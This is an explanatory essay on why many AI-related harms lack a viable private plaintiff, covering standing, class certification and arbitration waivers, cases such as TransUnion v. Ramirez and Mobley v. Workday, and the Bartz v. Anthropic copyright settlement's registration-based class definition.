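# AI harms that have no plaintiff, and the remedies that could reach them

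## What a private lawsuit needs, and four ways an AI harm can lack it

Tort law lets people who suffer a wrongful injury make whoever caused it pay. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. It applies to a new technology immediately, without a new statute. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that until stronger regulation arrives, tort law will be the main law governing the companies that build the most capable AI models. But it works only when a plaintiff sues, and for many of the harms that people attribute to AI or fear from it, nobody can or will.

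Megan Garcia was able to sue over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in 2024 after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. She sued the company and Google in a Florida federal court that October, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her suit and similar ones from parents in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Others have sued since, and by December 2026 a single San Francisco judge had 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

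Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI and tort law, describes another case in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. The developer of a leading model publishes information about the model and its training. Lagging companies use the information to catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care, which increases the danger to everybody. Weil favours broad liability for AI developers, but he thinks it neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first developer responsible for the consequences of such a race.

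Garcia could identify a person who died, a product he was using and two companies with money. The race might do far more damage than any one chatbot, but nobody can yet name a person it has hurt. Everyone bears the added risk equally, and if a disaster did come, it would also have depended on decisions that several other companies made after the original publication.

### What a plaintiff has to show

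A private suit needs a concrete injury, a legal claim that fits it, proof that the defendant caused it, a loss larger than the cost of suing, and a defendant able to pay. Courts enforce the first three. The law doesn't require the last two, but a lawyer has little reason to file a case they expect to cost more than it brings in.

The injury requirement is part of standing, the right to bring a case in court. A plaintiff in a US federal court must show that she has suffered or likely will suffer an injury, that the defendant likely caused or will cause it, and that the relief she wants would likely redress it. The Supreme Court restated this test in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), when it ruled that doctors and medical associations lacked standing to challenge looser rules for an abortion drug. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, and a sincere objection to what other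 people do is not an injury. Justia's *Substantial Interest*, a commentary on the Court's cases, explains that a concrete harm counts even if a great many people share it, but an abstract interest shared by all citizens does not. A citizen who is alarmed by the AI race is in roughly the same legal position as the doctors.

The plaintiff also needs a rule that makes the defendant's conduct a wrong. The usual one is negligence, for which she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her a kind of injury the law recognises. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, without proof that the defendant was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of dynamite and a pet tiger, whose owner is liable if it injures a neighbour, however good the fence was. Strict liability also covers defective products, which is why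 OpenAI and the families in San Francisco are arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service. The families reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects in a product's design. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue, than for physical injury or property damage, and many AI harms are purely financial.

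To prove cause, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between the two was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University depends on this kind of question. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A plaintiff can lose to that defence even when the injury is undisputed.

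A lawsuit also has to be worth its cost. Someone who has lost $400 will not spend $5,000 to get it back, even if a $4 precaution would have prevented the loss. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) uses a similar example to show that people can sue too little as well as too much. If suing were worthwhile, the company would take the precaution, and there would be no harm to sue over. The standard solution is the class action, one lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone with the same claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children proposed one against OpenAI in October 2026 over its collection of children's data. The San Francisco cases, by contrast, are separate lawsuits that California's Judicial Council put before one court because they raise common questions of law and fact,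 according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Each family has its own claim, which was worth bringing separately.

Last, the defendant must have the money. Lawyers call one that does not "judgment-proof".

A winning plaintiff may collect several kinds of damages. Compensatory damages equal the loss she proves, such as $3,000 of damage to her property, plus an amount for any pain and suffering. Courts add punitive damages only for especially bad conduct, to punish and deter it. Statutory damages are sums that a statute sets for certain violations, and the victim can claim them without proving her actual loss. A civil penalty is a fine that a government wins in a civil case, usually counted per violation, and victims have no automatic share in it.

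### Compensation and deterrence

Liability is mainly meant to compensate people for their losses and to give companies a reason to avoid causing them. (The Congressional Research Service adds punishment as a third purpose.) Shavell argues that deterrence has to provide much of the justification for liability, because lawsuits are a very expensive way of getting money to victims. He cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, a dollar or more goes on lawyers, litigants' time and other administrative costs. Ordinary insurance compensates victims far more cheaply. Some legal scholars would answer that a victim is owed redress from the person who wronged her, and that an insurance cheque is no substitute.

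A civil penalty paid into a state treasury may deter a company while its victims get nothing, and a public fund could pay victims in full without making the company any more careful. So someone choosing a remedy has to decide whether deterrence or compensation is needed more.

Under strict liability, a company takes the right amount of care only if its expected payment equals the expected harm. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if one happens. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. A company that always pays *h* after an accident faces this same sum, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is also best for society. If a company expects to pay less than the expected harm, it will take too little care; if it expects to pay more, it may take too much, or give up activities worth having. Excessive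 damages distort behavior less under negligence, because a company can avoid them by being careful, provided courts judge its care correctly.

Suppose an AI service has a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that does $50 million of harm. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 50. Expected harm would fall from $5 million a year to $1 million, so the company ought to buy the safeguard. Under strict liability, whether it will depends on how likely the victims are to sue and collect.

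| Chance that victims sue and collect | Company's expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with it | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | $2m + $1m = $3 million | Buy it |
| 30% | $1.5 million | $2m + $0.3m = $2.3 million | Skip it |
| 0% | Nothing | $2 million | Skip it |

The harm is the same in every row. The company stops buying the safeguard once the chance of having to pay damages falls below one half. (Under negligence the threshold would be 40%, if having the safeguard counted as due care and freed the company from all damages.) Here the safeguard is all or nothing. A company that can adjust its spending on care gradually spends somewhat too little under strict liability if it is held liable only some of the time.

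Shavell gives the textbook fix: if the chance of having to pay is *q*, raise the damages from *h* to *h/q*. In the 30% row, courts would award about $167 million for $50 million of harm, which brings the expected payment back to $5 million. On paper, this works if the company has $167 million. It doesn't help in the bottom row, where the chance of having to pay is zero, so the expected payment stays at zero however high the damages are. Where there is never a plaintiff, somebody else has to bring the case, or the pressure on the company has to come from outside the courts.

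Even when there are plenty of plaintiffs, liability can also discourage the research that everyone else relies on to learn about the risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that investigates the dangers of its own models and publishes what it finds may be creating evidence for the next suit against it. He concludes that courts are not enough without advance regulation, however well judges develop the doctrine.

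### Four questions to ask of a harm

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation, including the chance that the party at fault could not pay in full and the chance that it would never face a suit. For AI, it helps to break that last chance into its likely causes, which gives four questions.

1. Is the loss spread too thinly? Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and the harms they allege include damage to users' critical thinking, as Bernard and Hendrix report. A person who reasons slightly worse than she did last year has no loss that would repay a lawyer's time, and she would struggle to prove it anyway.
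2. Did the victim miss a legal formality? Some rights are worth suing over only if the holder did the paperwork in time. The main AI example is authors who never registered their copyrights.
3. Has the harm happened yet? AI executives now say that their own technology could threaten humanity's existence, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* takes up whether anyone could go to court to stop it beforehand. The lawyers' answer, in its headline, is "Not So Fast".
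4. Could the defendant pay? Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, holds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible.

Garcia's case raises none of these problems. The race between developers raises at least two, because the risk falls on everyone and the harm has not happened yet. If the race ended in catastrophe, there would also be too little money to pay damages. The four questions cover only whether a worthwhile suit is possible, so the Florida State plaintiff may have no trouble with any of them and still lose on duty or causation.

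### Whether the gaps are deliberate

The answers also depend on where the plaintiff sues. The federal standing test comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which binds only federal courts, and state courts can be more permissive. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state's constitution does not require the federal kind of injury when a statute gives the plaintiff a right to sue. Outside the United States, Dutch law lets foundations sue to protect an interest that many people share, and Indian courts have heard petitions since the early 1980s from people who were not injured themselves but sued in the public interest. Looser standing rules can let someone with an abstract injury sue, but they don't help when recovering a $400 loss would take $5,000 in legal fees or when the defendant has no money to pay.

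Many judges would say that the system is sometimes working as it should when a harm has no plaintiff. One argument in the abortion-drug case was that the doctors must have standing because otherwise perhaps nobody would. The Court rejected this argument, as it had before, and said that some issues may be left to the political and democratic processes. The law professor Robert Pushaw (2024) explains that, on this reasoning, judges remedy actual injuries inflicted by an adversary, while elected officials make policy. He is unconvinced by the practice, arguing that the tests for injury, cause and remedy are so malleable that judges can easily manipulate them.

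The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects in *Article III Standing* that federal courts now dismiss privacy suits for lack of a "concrete harm" even when the company clearly broke the law. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) sees the same practice spreading to AI cases, where plaintiffs who cannot describe their injury concretely enough get no relief. She argues that such rulings already affect which AI harms the law recognizes.

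The separation-of-powers argument seems strongest in cases like the AI race, where a judge would have to decide how fast an industry should move. It is much weaker where Congress has already banned the conduct and given victims a right to sue, because a court that turns them away overrides the elected branch it means to respect. The argument also doesn't justify leaving victims unpaid when a company is insolvent, since a court may already have found a real injury and ordered payment.

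## Harms spread too thinly for anyone to sue

Suppose an online shop's pricing software overcharges a customer by $15. She has a real injury and probably a valid claim, but suing would cost her more than $15. If screening software marks down a job applicant, he may lose the job, which would be worth suing over, but he never sees the score and assumes somebody better applied. Fake videos can lead voters to doubt genuine footage too. Everyone shares that loss, and no voter can identify her own part of it.

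Diffuse harm is harm spread over so many people, or over society at large, that no one person has a claim worth bringing. The overcharge and the fake videos are both diffuse harms. The hidden score is slightly different, because the man might have a very good claim if he knew about the score.

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Beyond the individual* (2021), separates individual, collective and societal harm. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to stop a Black man wrongly, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harm to everyone in his position. Societal harm is damage to an interest that society holds beyond that sum, such as living in a country that treats its citizens equally. People the system never scans lose that too. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, because a lawsuit can add up individual claims but can't easily create one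 where no individual has any. This is true even if, as an economist might object, society has no interests apart from its members' and societal harm is only a great many small, indirect losses.

Smuha also names three obstacles to challenging these harms. The "threshold problem" is that a loss may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. The "knowledge gap problem" is that victims may not notice the harm or be able to prove its source. The "egocentrism problem" is that people agree to hand over their data in return for something they want, and their consent undermines legal challenges to uses of the data that also hurt people who never agreed.

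### Small losses and the class action

Class actions exist for cases like a $15 overcharge. Lawyers can spend heavily on such a case because they expect a share of a large recovery. But a judge must first certify the class, which means agreeing that the claims belong together. In federal court the members must share a question whose answer would help resolve all their claims at once. In most class actions for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones.

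In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, and the Court found nothing that connected their reasons. If one algorithm had made those decisions, the women would have had a better argument, because an expert could test the algorithm for bias and the result would bear on every claim. Tenants who accuse landlords of fixing rents through RealPage's pricing software make a similar argument. The defendants answer that the software only recommended rents and that each landlord made its own decision.

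AI can also make a class harder to certify, because it lets a company treat every customer differently. A brokerage that used to post the same misleading brochure to all its clients may now use a chatbot that gives each of them different advice, and might give the same client different advice tomorrow. If the clients sue for deception, the judge may have to examine the conversations one by one. (Human brokers also talked to their clients separately, so the chatbot makes a class harder only where it replaces something uniform.)

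Suppose an AI service wrongly adds a $15 fee to the bills of 20 million people, for a total harm of $300 million. Filing a civil suit in federal court costs about $400, and even small-claims courts commonly charge more than $15. A customer who wins may get the filing fee back, but she will still have spent an afternoon recovering $15.

| | If the judge certifies a class | If the judge refuses |
|---|---|---|
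| Most the company could owe in compensation | $300 million | $15 to each person who sues alone |
| Lawyers' fee, at 25% of the recovery | Up to $75 million | $3.75 per case |
| Most each customer could receive | $11.25 after the fee | $15, less the cost of suing |
| A $20 million fix that would have prevented the error | Worth buying if the chance of losing in full is above 1 in 15 | Not worth buying |

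If 1,000 customers sued individually and won, the company would owe them $15,000 in total. Nearly all of what the case is worth therefore depends on whether the court certifies a class, so companies fight certification hard. Certifying a class does more to deter companies than to compensate customers, since many customers never claim such small amounts.

Now suppose the service sets a personal price for each customer, and its software overcharges a quarter of them by $60. The total harm is still $300 million, but 15 million of the 20 million customers have lost nothing, and a judge would want a reliable way to tell them apart from the others. The class may survive if the company's records show what each person should have paid, but probably not if the only way to find out is to reconstruct 20 million transactions individually.

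A company can also stop its customers from forming a class. Terms of service often require users to give up class actions and take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. The Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, it enforced a class waiver even though proving one merchant's claim would have cost far more than the merchant could win. If the 20 million customers accepted such a clause, the right-hand column of the table probably applies to them, however similar their claims are.

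Arbitration clauses bind only people who agreed to them. A federal judge refused to order arbitration in a suit over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, xAI's paid chatbot subscription, because the notice of terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough (listed among the related reports in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A job applicant scored by an employer's software, or a writer whose work a developer copied, often has no agreement with the AI company, so arbitration is mainly an obstacle for the company's own users.

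### Harms the victim cannot see

The leading case on hidden errors concerns a service that TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold to businesses. The service checked their customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. In 2011 a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of one of these alerts, and his wife had to buy it in her own name.

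Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act let them sue over wilful violations for statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 each, punitive damages and attorney's fees. A jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million altogether. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

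In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could recover damages for the inaccurate alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent those 1,853 people's reports to outside businesses during the seven months the case covered. The other 6,332 had alerts in TransUnion's internal files, but both sides agreed that it had not sent them to any potential creditor in that period. At the same average award, cutting the class to 1,853 would reduce the total award from $40 million to about $9 million.

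Under the majority's test, an injury is concrete if it has a "close relationship" to a kind of harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Physical injury and lost money pass easily. A false report sent to a car dealer passes because it resembles defamation. An alert that stayed in an internal file did not pass, and the majority compared it to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. It failed even though Congress had created the right to sue and the parties assumed TransUnion had broken the law for all 8,185 class members.

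The majority also objected that the 6,332 victims had not shown they even knew about the alerts, and that many would have learned of their "injury" only when a cheque arrived. The justices left open whether someone who knew about an alert and was distressed by it might have standing.

The implications for AI are easy to overstate. An employer that rejects an applicant because of a score has used the score against him, so he is much closer to Ramirez than to the people whose alerts never left the database. But it is hard to find out which group he belongs to because the evidence is on the company's computers, and by the time of a trial each class member needs proof of his own injury to collect damages.

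Judges in New York have disagreed about how the test applies to AI training. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act sometimes forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name. Raw Story and AlterNet, two news organisations that had published more than 400,000 articles, accused OpenAI of removing this information from articles it used to train ChatGPT. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit for lack of a concrete injury. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), she ruled out damages and an injunction, and refused to let the publishers amend their complaint.

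Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same court, reached the opposite conclusion when the news site The Intercept made a similar claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he held that although the right was fairly new, violating it caused the same kind of harm that courts had long recognised in copyright suits. Both judges applied the same Supreme Court test, and Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) attributes their disagreement to how each court characterised the harm.

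Rakoff's view has had more support since. In April 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025) found that several other news publishers, including the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting, had standing for claims of this type. Raw Story and AlterNet asked the court to reconsider, pointing out that they were the only plaintiffs in the combined litigation to have lost on standing. Judge Sidney Stein refused in June 2025, according to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a page on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks AI copyright cases.

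The federal appeals court for New York heard the publishers' appeal on March 18, 2026. One question is whether they should have been allowed to investigate if OpenAI had disseminated their articles. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the panel seemed sceptical of OpenAI, but had reported no decision by August 2026. *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reports that one judge expressed surprise that OpenAI's lawyer couldn't explain whether its system had duplicated the articles. People affected by what happens inside a training pipeline rarely have evidence of it, and a ruling for the publishers would make it easier to sue.

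### A hidden score that found a plaintiff

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main example of people suing over AI decisions they could not see. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, many of them to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. He and four other plaintiffs inferred this from a pattern across many applications, which someone who applied only once could not do. According to a May 2025 order of the Northern District of California, the four, all over forty, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

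Workday doesn't hire the applicants, so the plaintiffs had to explain why discrimination law applied to it. The court rejected their argument that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. Suing the vendor also makes it easier for applicants to bring their claims as a group, because they can challenge one company's software instead of the hiring practices of hundreds of employers.

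In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally approved a collective action on the age claim, which resembles a class action except that people must opt in. The law firm DWT (2025) explains that the standard is typically lenient at this first step, and that the court looks much harder after the two sides exchange evidence. Workday argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, but the judge found enough in common because the plaintiffs alleged a single policy of using AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she treated the shared injury as losing the chance to compete on an equal footing.

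Defining the injury as an unfair contest, rather than a lost job, avoids a problem of proof. Suppose a biased tool rejects 12,000 older applicants and a fair one would have rejected 9,000. The bias caused 3,000 rejections, but there may be no way to tell which ones, partly because two equally fair tools could reject different people. Hardly any applicant could prove that the bias lost them a job, but all 12,000 went through an unfair contest. The law professor David Rosenberg proposed a compromise for toxic chemical cases, where victims face the same uncertainty. Applied here, it would divide the damages for 3,000 rejections among all 12,000 applicants, so that each received a quarter of full compensation. The company would pay for exactly the harm it did, but no one would be fully compensated, and 9,000 people would be paid for a rejection they would have had anyway. Courts have been reluctant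 to adopt this approach without legislation.

Finding the applicants was also hard. In the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, the judge accepted that publishing Workday's customer list could hurt the company, so people who wanted to join the case would have to type in employers' names themselves. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Some of the 2026 rulings favored Workday and others favored the plaintiffs. In January the judge said the evidence suggested that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and in June she ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. She also let claims under California law proceed. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether federal age discrimination law allows applicants to sue over disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected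 group, intentionally or not. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists these rulings.

The plaintiffs now want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the existing age collective, Bot Mutiny reports. Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000 at all. Employers switch the features on and configure them separately, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature, and the same from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

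The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail everywhere. A biased tool could raise the rejection rate considerably and applicants would still describe the same experience. A proper test would compare rejection rates by age, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Workday's point about missing evidence is more serious, because a person the software never scored was not injured by it. Nobody has yet proved discrimination, but the case has survived for more than three years, and most hidden harms do not get that far in court.

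It has also lost a possible ally in the government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

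### Losses to things everyone shares

A class action combines claims that people already have, so it does little for damage to elections or to trustworthy information. A candidate defamed by a fake video can sue over her own reputation, but a voter who merely trusts the news less has no comparable claim, even if 100 million others are affected in the same way.

The labour market is a more awkward case because some of the losses are large and easy to see. A translator who loses her job to software knows what she has lost, but the law does not generally treat buying a cheaper tool as a wrong against the person it replaces. Other translators' pay may slip a little, with no single employer responsible. Smuha observes that societal harm often builds up from repeated use of AI by many organisations, and appears only much later.

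Congress can't solve this simply by giving everyone a right to sue. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court considered a hypothetical law that gave every American a right to clean air and let them collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution law. The majority said that people the pollution had not harmed could not sue under it in federal court. A statutory right to honest information would probably meet the same objection. The four dissenting justices would have given Congress much more room to create individual rights and let people sue when a company violates them.

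European law has similar gaps. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, finds that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) criticized two EU liability measures then under negotiation for focusing on material harm and neglecting immaterial, purely financial and societal harm.

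Smuha would borrow from environmental law, which faced this problem earlier. EU rules require an impact assessment with public participation for projects likely to have significant environmental effects. The European Environment Agency gathers independent information on the state of the environment. Members of the public can request environmental information from the authorities, comment on plans and challenge unlawful decisions without first proving a personal injury. Smuha proposes equivalents for AI, starting with systems that public authorities use, though she concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. These procedures mostly aim to prevent or expose harm and would not compensate anyone, but they may be the best available remedy when no one can say how much any one person lost.

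### How to recognise a harm of this kind

A few checks will usually show whether a harm belongs here, and which obstacle is responsible.

- Divide the total loss by the number of victims and compare the result with the cost of one lawsuit. If a statute offers a fixed sum or pays the winner's lawyer, count that too, because it can make even a tiny loss worth suing over.
- Ask how a victim would find out. If the only evidence is in the company's own records, a suit may depend on a leak, an investigation or somebody like Mobley who runs into the same system again and again.
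- Imagine that one particular person had escaped the harm. If it is impossible to say what would have been different for her, the loss probably falls on a shared good.
- Ask whether proving one person's case would prove most of everyone else's, and whether the victims have waived class actions. A small loss with common proof and no waiver already has a workable private remedy.

The states' allegation that ChatGPT damages its users' critical thinking fails the last check as well as the first, because proof would probably vary with how each person used the chatbot.

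## Harms to authors who never registered their work

An author whose book an AI company has pirated avoids most of the problems described so far. She can identify the company, it can probably pay, and courts have long treated unauthorised copying as an injury. But if nobody registered the book with the US Copyright Office in time, she may have no case worth bringing. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest copyright class settlement in history, payment depended on when a book was registered.

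Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began collecting pirated books in 2021. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), a co-founder first downloaded 196,640 books from a collection called Books3, then about five million files from the pirate library LibGen. In July 2022 it took at least two million more from another, PiLiMi. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on their books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not, at least on the evidence then before him. In July he certified a class for the piracy claim, and in August Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

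Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. It covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records claims for 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the typical rate for a class action at around 10%. First payments of $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total, were to go out in the week of November 23, 2026. Authors usually split the money equally with their publishers. Under the order, any final balance will go to an organisation whose work serves the victims' interests, an arrangement known as cy pres.

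### Why seven million files became 482,460 works

The settlement covers about one work for every fifteen files, but this ratio does not measure the share of authors who went unpaid. Publishers Weekly reported that many files were duplicates or were not books, and that a large number of titles were unregistered. The LibGen download alone contained two copies of Graeber's *The Good Nurse*. Anthropic's expert looked for 82 popular titles and found at least 65 of them in each of the three collections. Neither side counted the overlap systematically, though Anthropic assumed five million different works when it estimated its possible damages.

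If the figure of five million works is right, about nine in ten fell outside the settlement. Lea Bishop, a law professor who objected to the settlement, put the number of excluded foreign and unregistered works at more than two million, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026). She was arguing against the settlement, so her figure may be high, but even if it is four times too high, the settlement excluded about as many works as it covered.

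Anthropic had a large financial stake in the definition. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that the company had agreed to pay another $3,000 for every work above 500,000. Adding two million works would have cost it about $6 billion more.

### How a book got into the class

A book had to pass five tests.

1. Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi. Judge Alsup left out the Books3 collection because its files came with too little information to identify titles and authors reliably.
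2. It had an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, Amazon's own product number.
3. Somebody registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of its first publication.
4. The registration came before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of first publication.
5. It was on the Works List, the final list that the two sides gave the court.

The third and fourth tests are easy to confuse. For a book that Anthropic downloaded in June 2021, they work like this:

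| First published | Registered | In the class? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | March 2018 | Yes |
| January 2018 | June 2020 | Yes, because registration came within five years and before the download |
| January 2018 | September 2021 | No, because registration came after the download |
| January 2010 | June 2019 | No, because registration took more than five years |
| May 2021 | July 2021 | Yes, because registration came within three months of publication |

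The court's reasons were mostly about proof. ISBNs and ASINs let the lawyers match a file to a book, and the book to its registration. If the owner registers within five years, courts presume the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate, including the owner's name, are correct. Without this presumption, the owner has to prove those facts herself, which adds to the cost of a case, as the Authors Guild notes. The fourth test meant every member could seek statutory damages. Alsup thought this avoided a conflict between members who had that option and members who would have to prove their actual losses.

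*Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains the fifth test. The judge made the list conclusive because an owner whose book met the definition but was missing from the list might never receive notice, and nobody could be sure later whether she had given up her claim.

Ownership could be complicated even for registered works. Bartz and Johnson were unsuitable as class representatives because they had transferred their rights to companies they owned, and the companies had to replace them.

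Other plaintiffs may define their classes more narrowly. In a later case, publishers have proposed a class limited to books with ISBNs. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* objects that this would exclude most self-published books, including registered ones.

### The two registration rules

In the United States, as in most countries, an author owns the copyright in a book as soon as she writes it, even if she never registers it. Registration becomes important when she wants to sue.

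Under section 411(a) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a US work cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that applying is not enough. But an owner can register after the infringement and then sue over it, so she usually has to pay a fee and wait.

Section 411(a) does not apply to foreign works, because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids member countries from making foreign authors' rights depend on formalities. Whether a book counts as foreign usually depends on where it was first published. A novel first published in Milan is a foreign work even if an American wrote it. One published on the same day in London and New York is normally a US work.

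Section 412 does more to weaken a late claim. If somebody starts copying a published book before it is registered, the owner cannot get statutory damages or attorney's fees for that infringement unless the book is registered within three months of publication. The rule covers foreign works too. The Milanese publisher can sue in an American court without registering, but it can recover only what it can prove.

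Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the *Bartz* class included foreign owners who had registered their works in the United States in time. Foreign owners are less likely to have registered there, but descriptions of the settlement as excluding all foreign works are wrong.

### What the excluded authors can still do

Dozens of people filed objections, and many wanted the judge to widen the definition or add books to the list. The objectors included several Italian publishers, such as Garzanti and Longanesi. Bishop asked to argue that the court had unlawfully excluded foreign and unregistered authors, but the judge did not let her speak at the hearing because she was not a class member.

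In the final order, Martínez-Olguín held that people outside a class have no standing to object to its settlement. She added that the settlement did not affect works missing from the list, so their owners' claims against Anthropic were "preserved". The reasoning is legally sound, since a settlement does not take away the claims of people it does not bind, but the preserved claims may be worth very little.

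Without statutory damages, an owner can recover her actual loss and any profit the infringer made from the copying. If Anthropic should have bought the book, she lost one sale, worth perhaps $15. She could instead claim a lost licence fee. Publishers Weekly mentions a deal in which a technology company paid HarperCollins $5,000 per book, to be split between author and publisher. But that fee was for AI training, which Alsup ruled was fair use in the three writers' case, so another judge might decide that Anthropic did not need such a licence.

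Profits would be even harder to recover. Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had used no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections to train any model it released commercially. If that is true, an author would struggle to connect any of Anthropic's revenue to her book.

The hourly rates of the lawyers for the *Bartz* class ran from $550 to $2,250. The table uses the lowest.

| | Registered in time | Not registered in time |
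|---|---|---|
| Possible award for one book | Usually $750 to $150,000, though $200 is possible if the copying was innocent | About $15 for a lost sale, or perhaps $5,000 for a lost licence |
| Can the court order Anthropic to pay the author's lawyer? | Yes | No |
| Lawyer's time the award would buy at $550 an hour | About 80 minutes to 270 hours | Under 2 minutes to 9 hours |

Nine hours of legal work would not be enough to bring a contested copyright case to trial. One of Anthropic's lawyers had opposed the class action, arguing that statutory damages were "designed to give litigation value to each individual case", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. If he was right about their purpose, a case without such damages has little litigation value.

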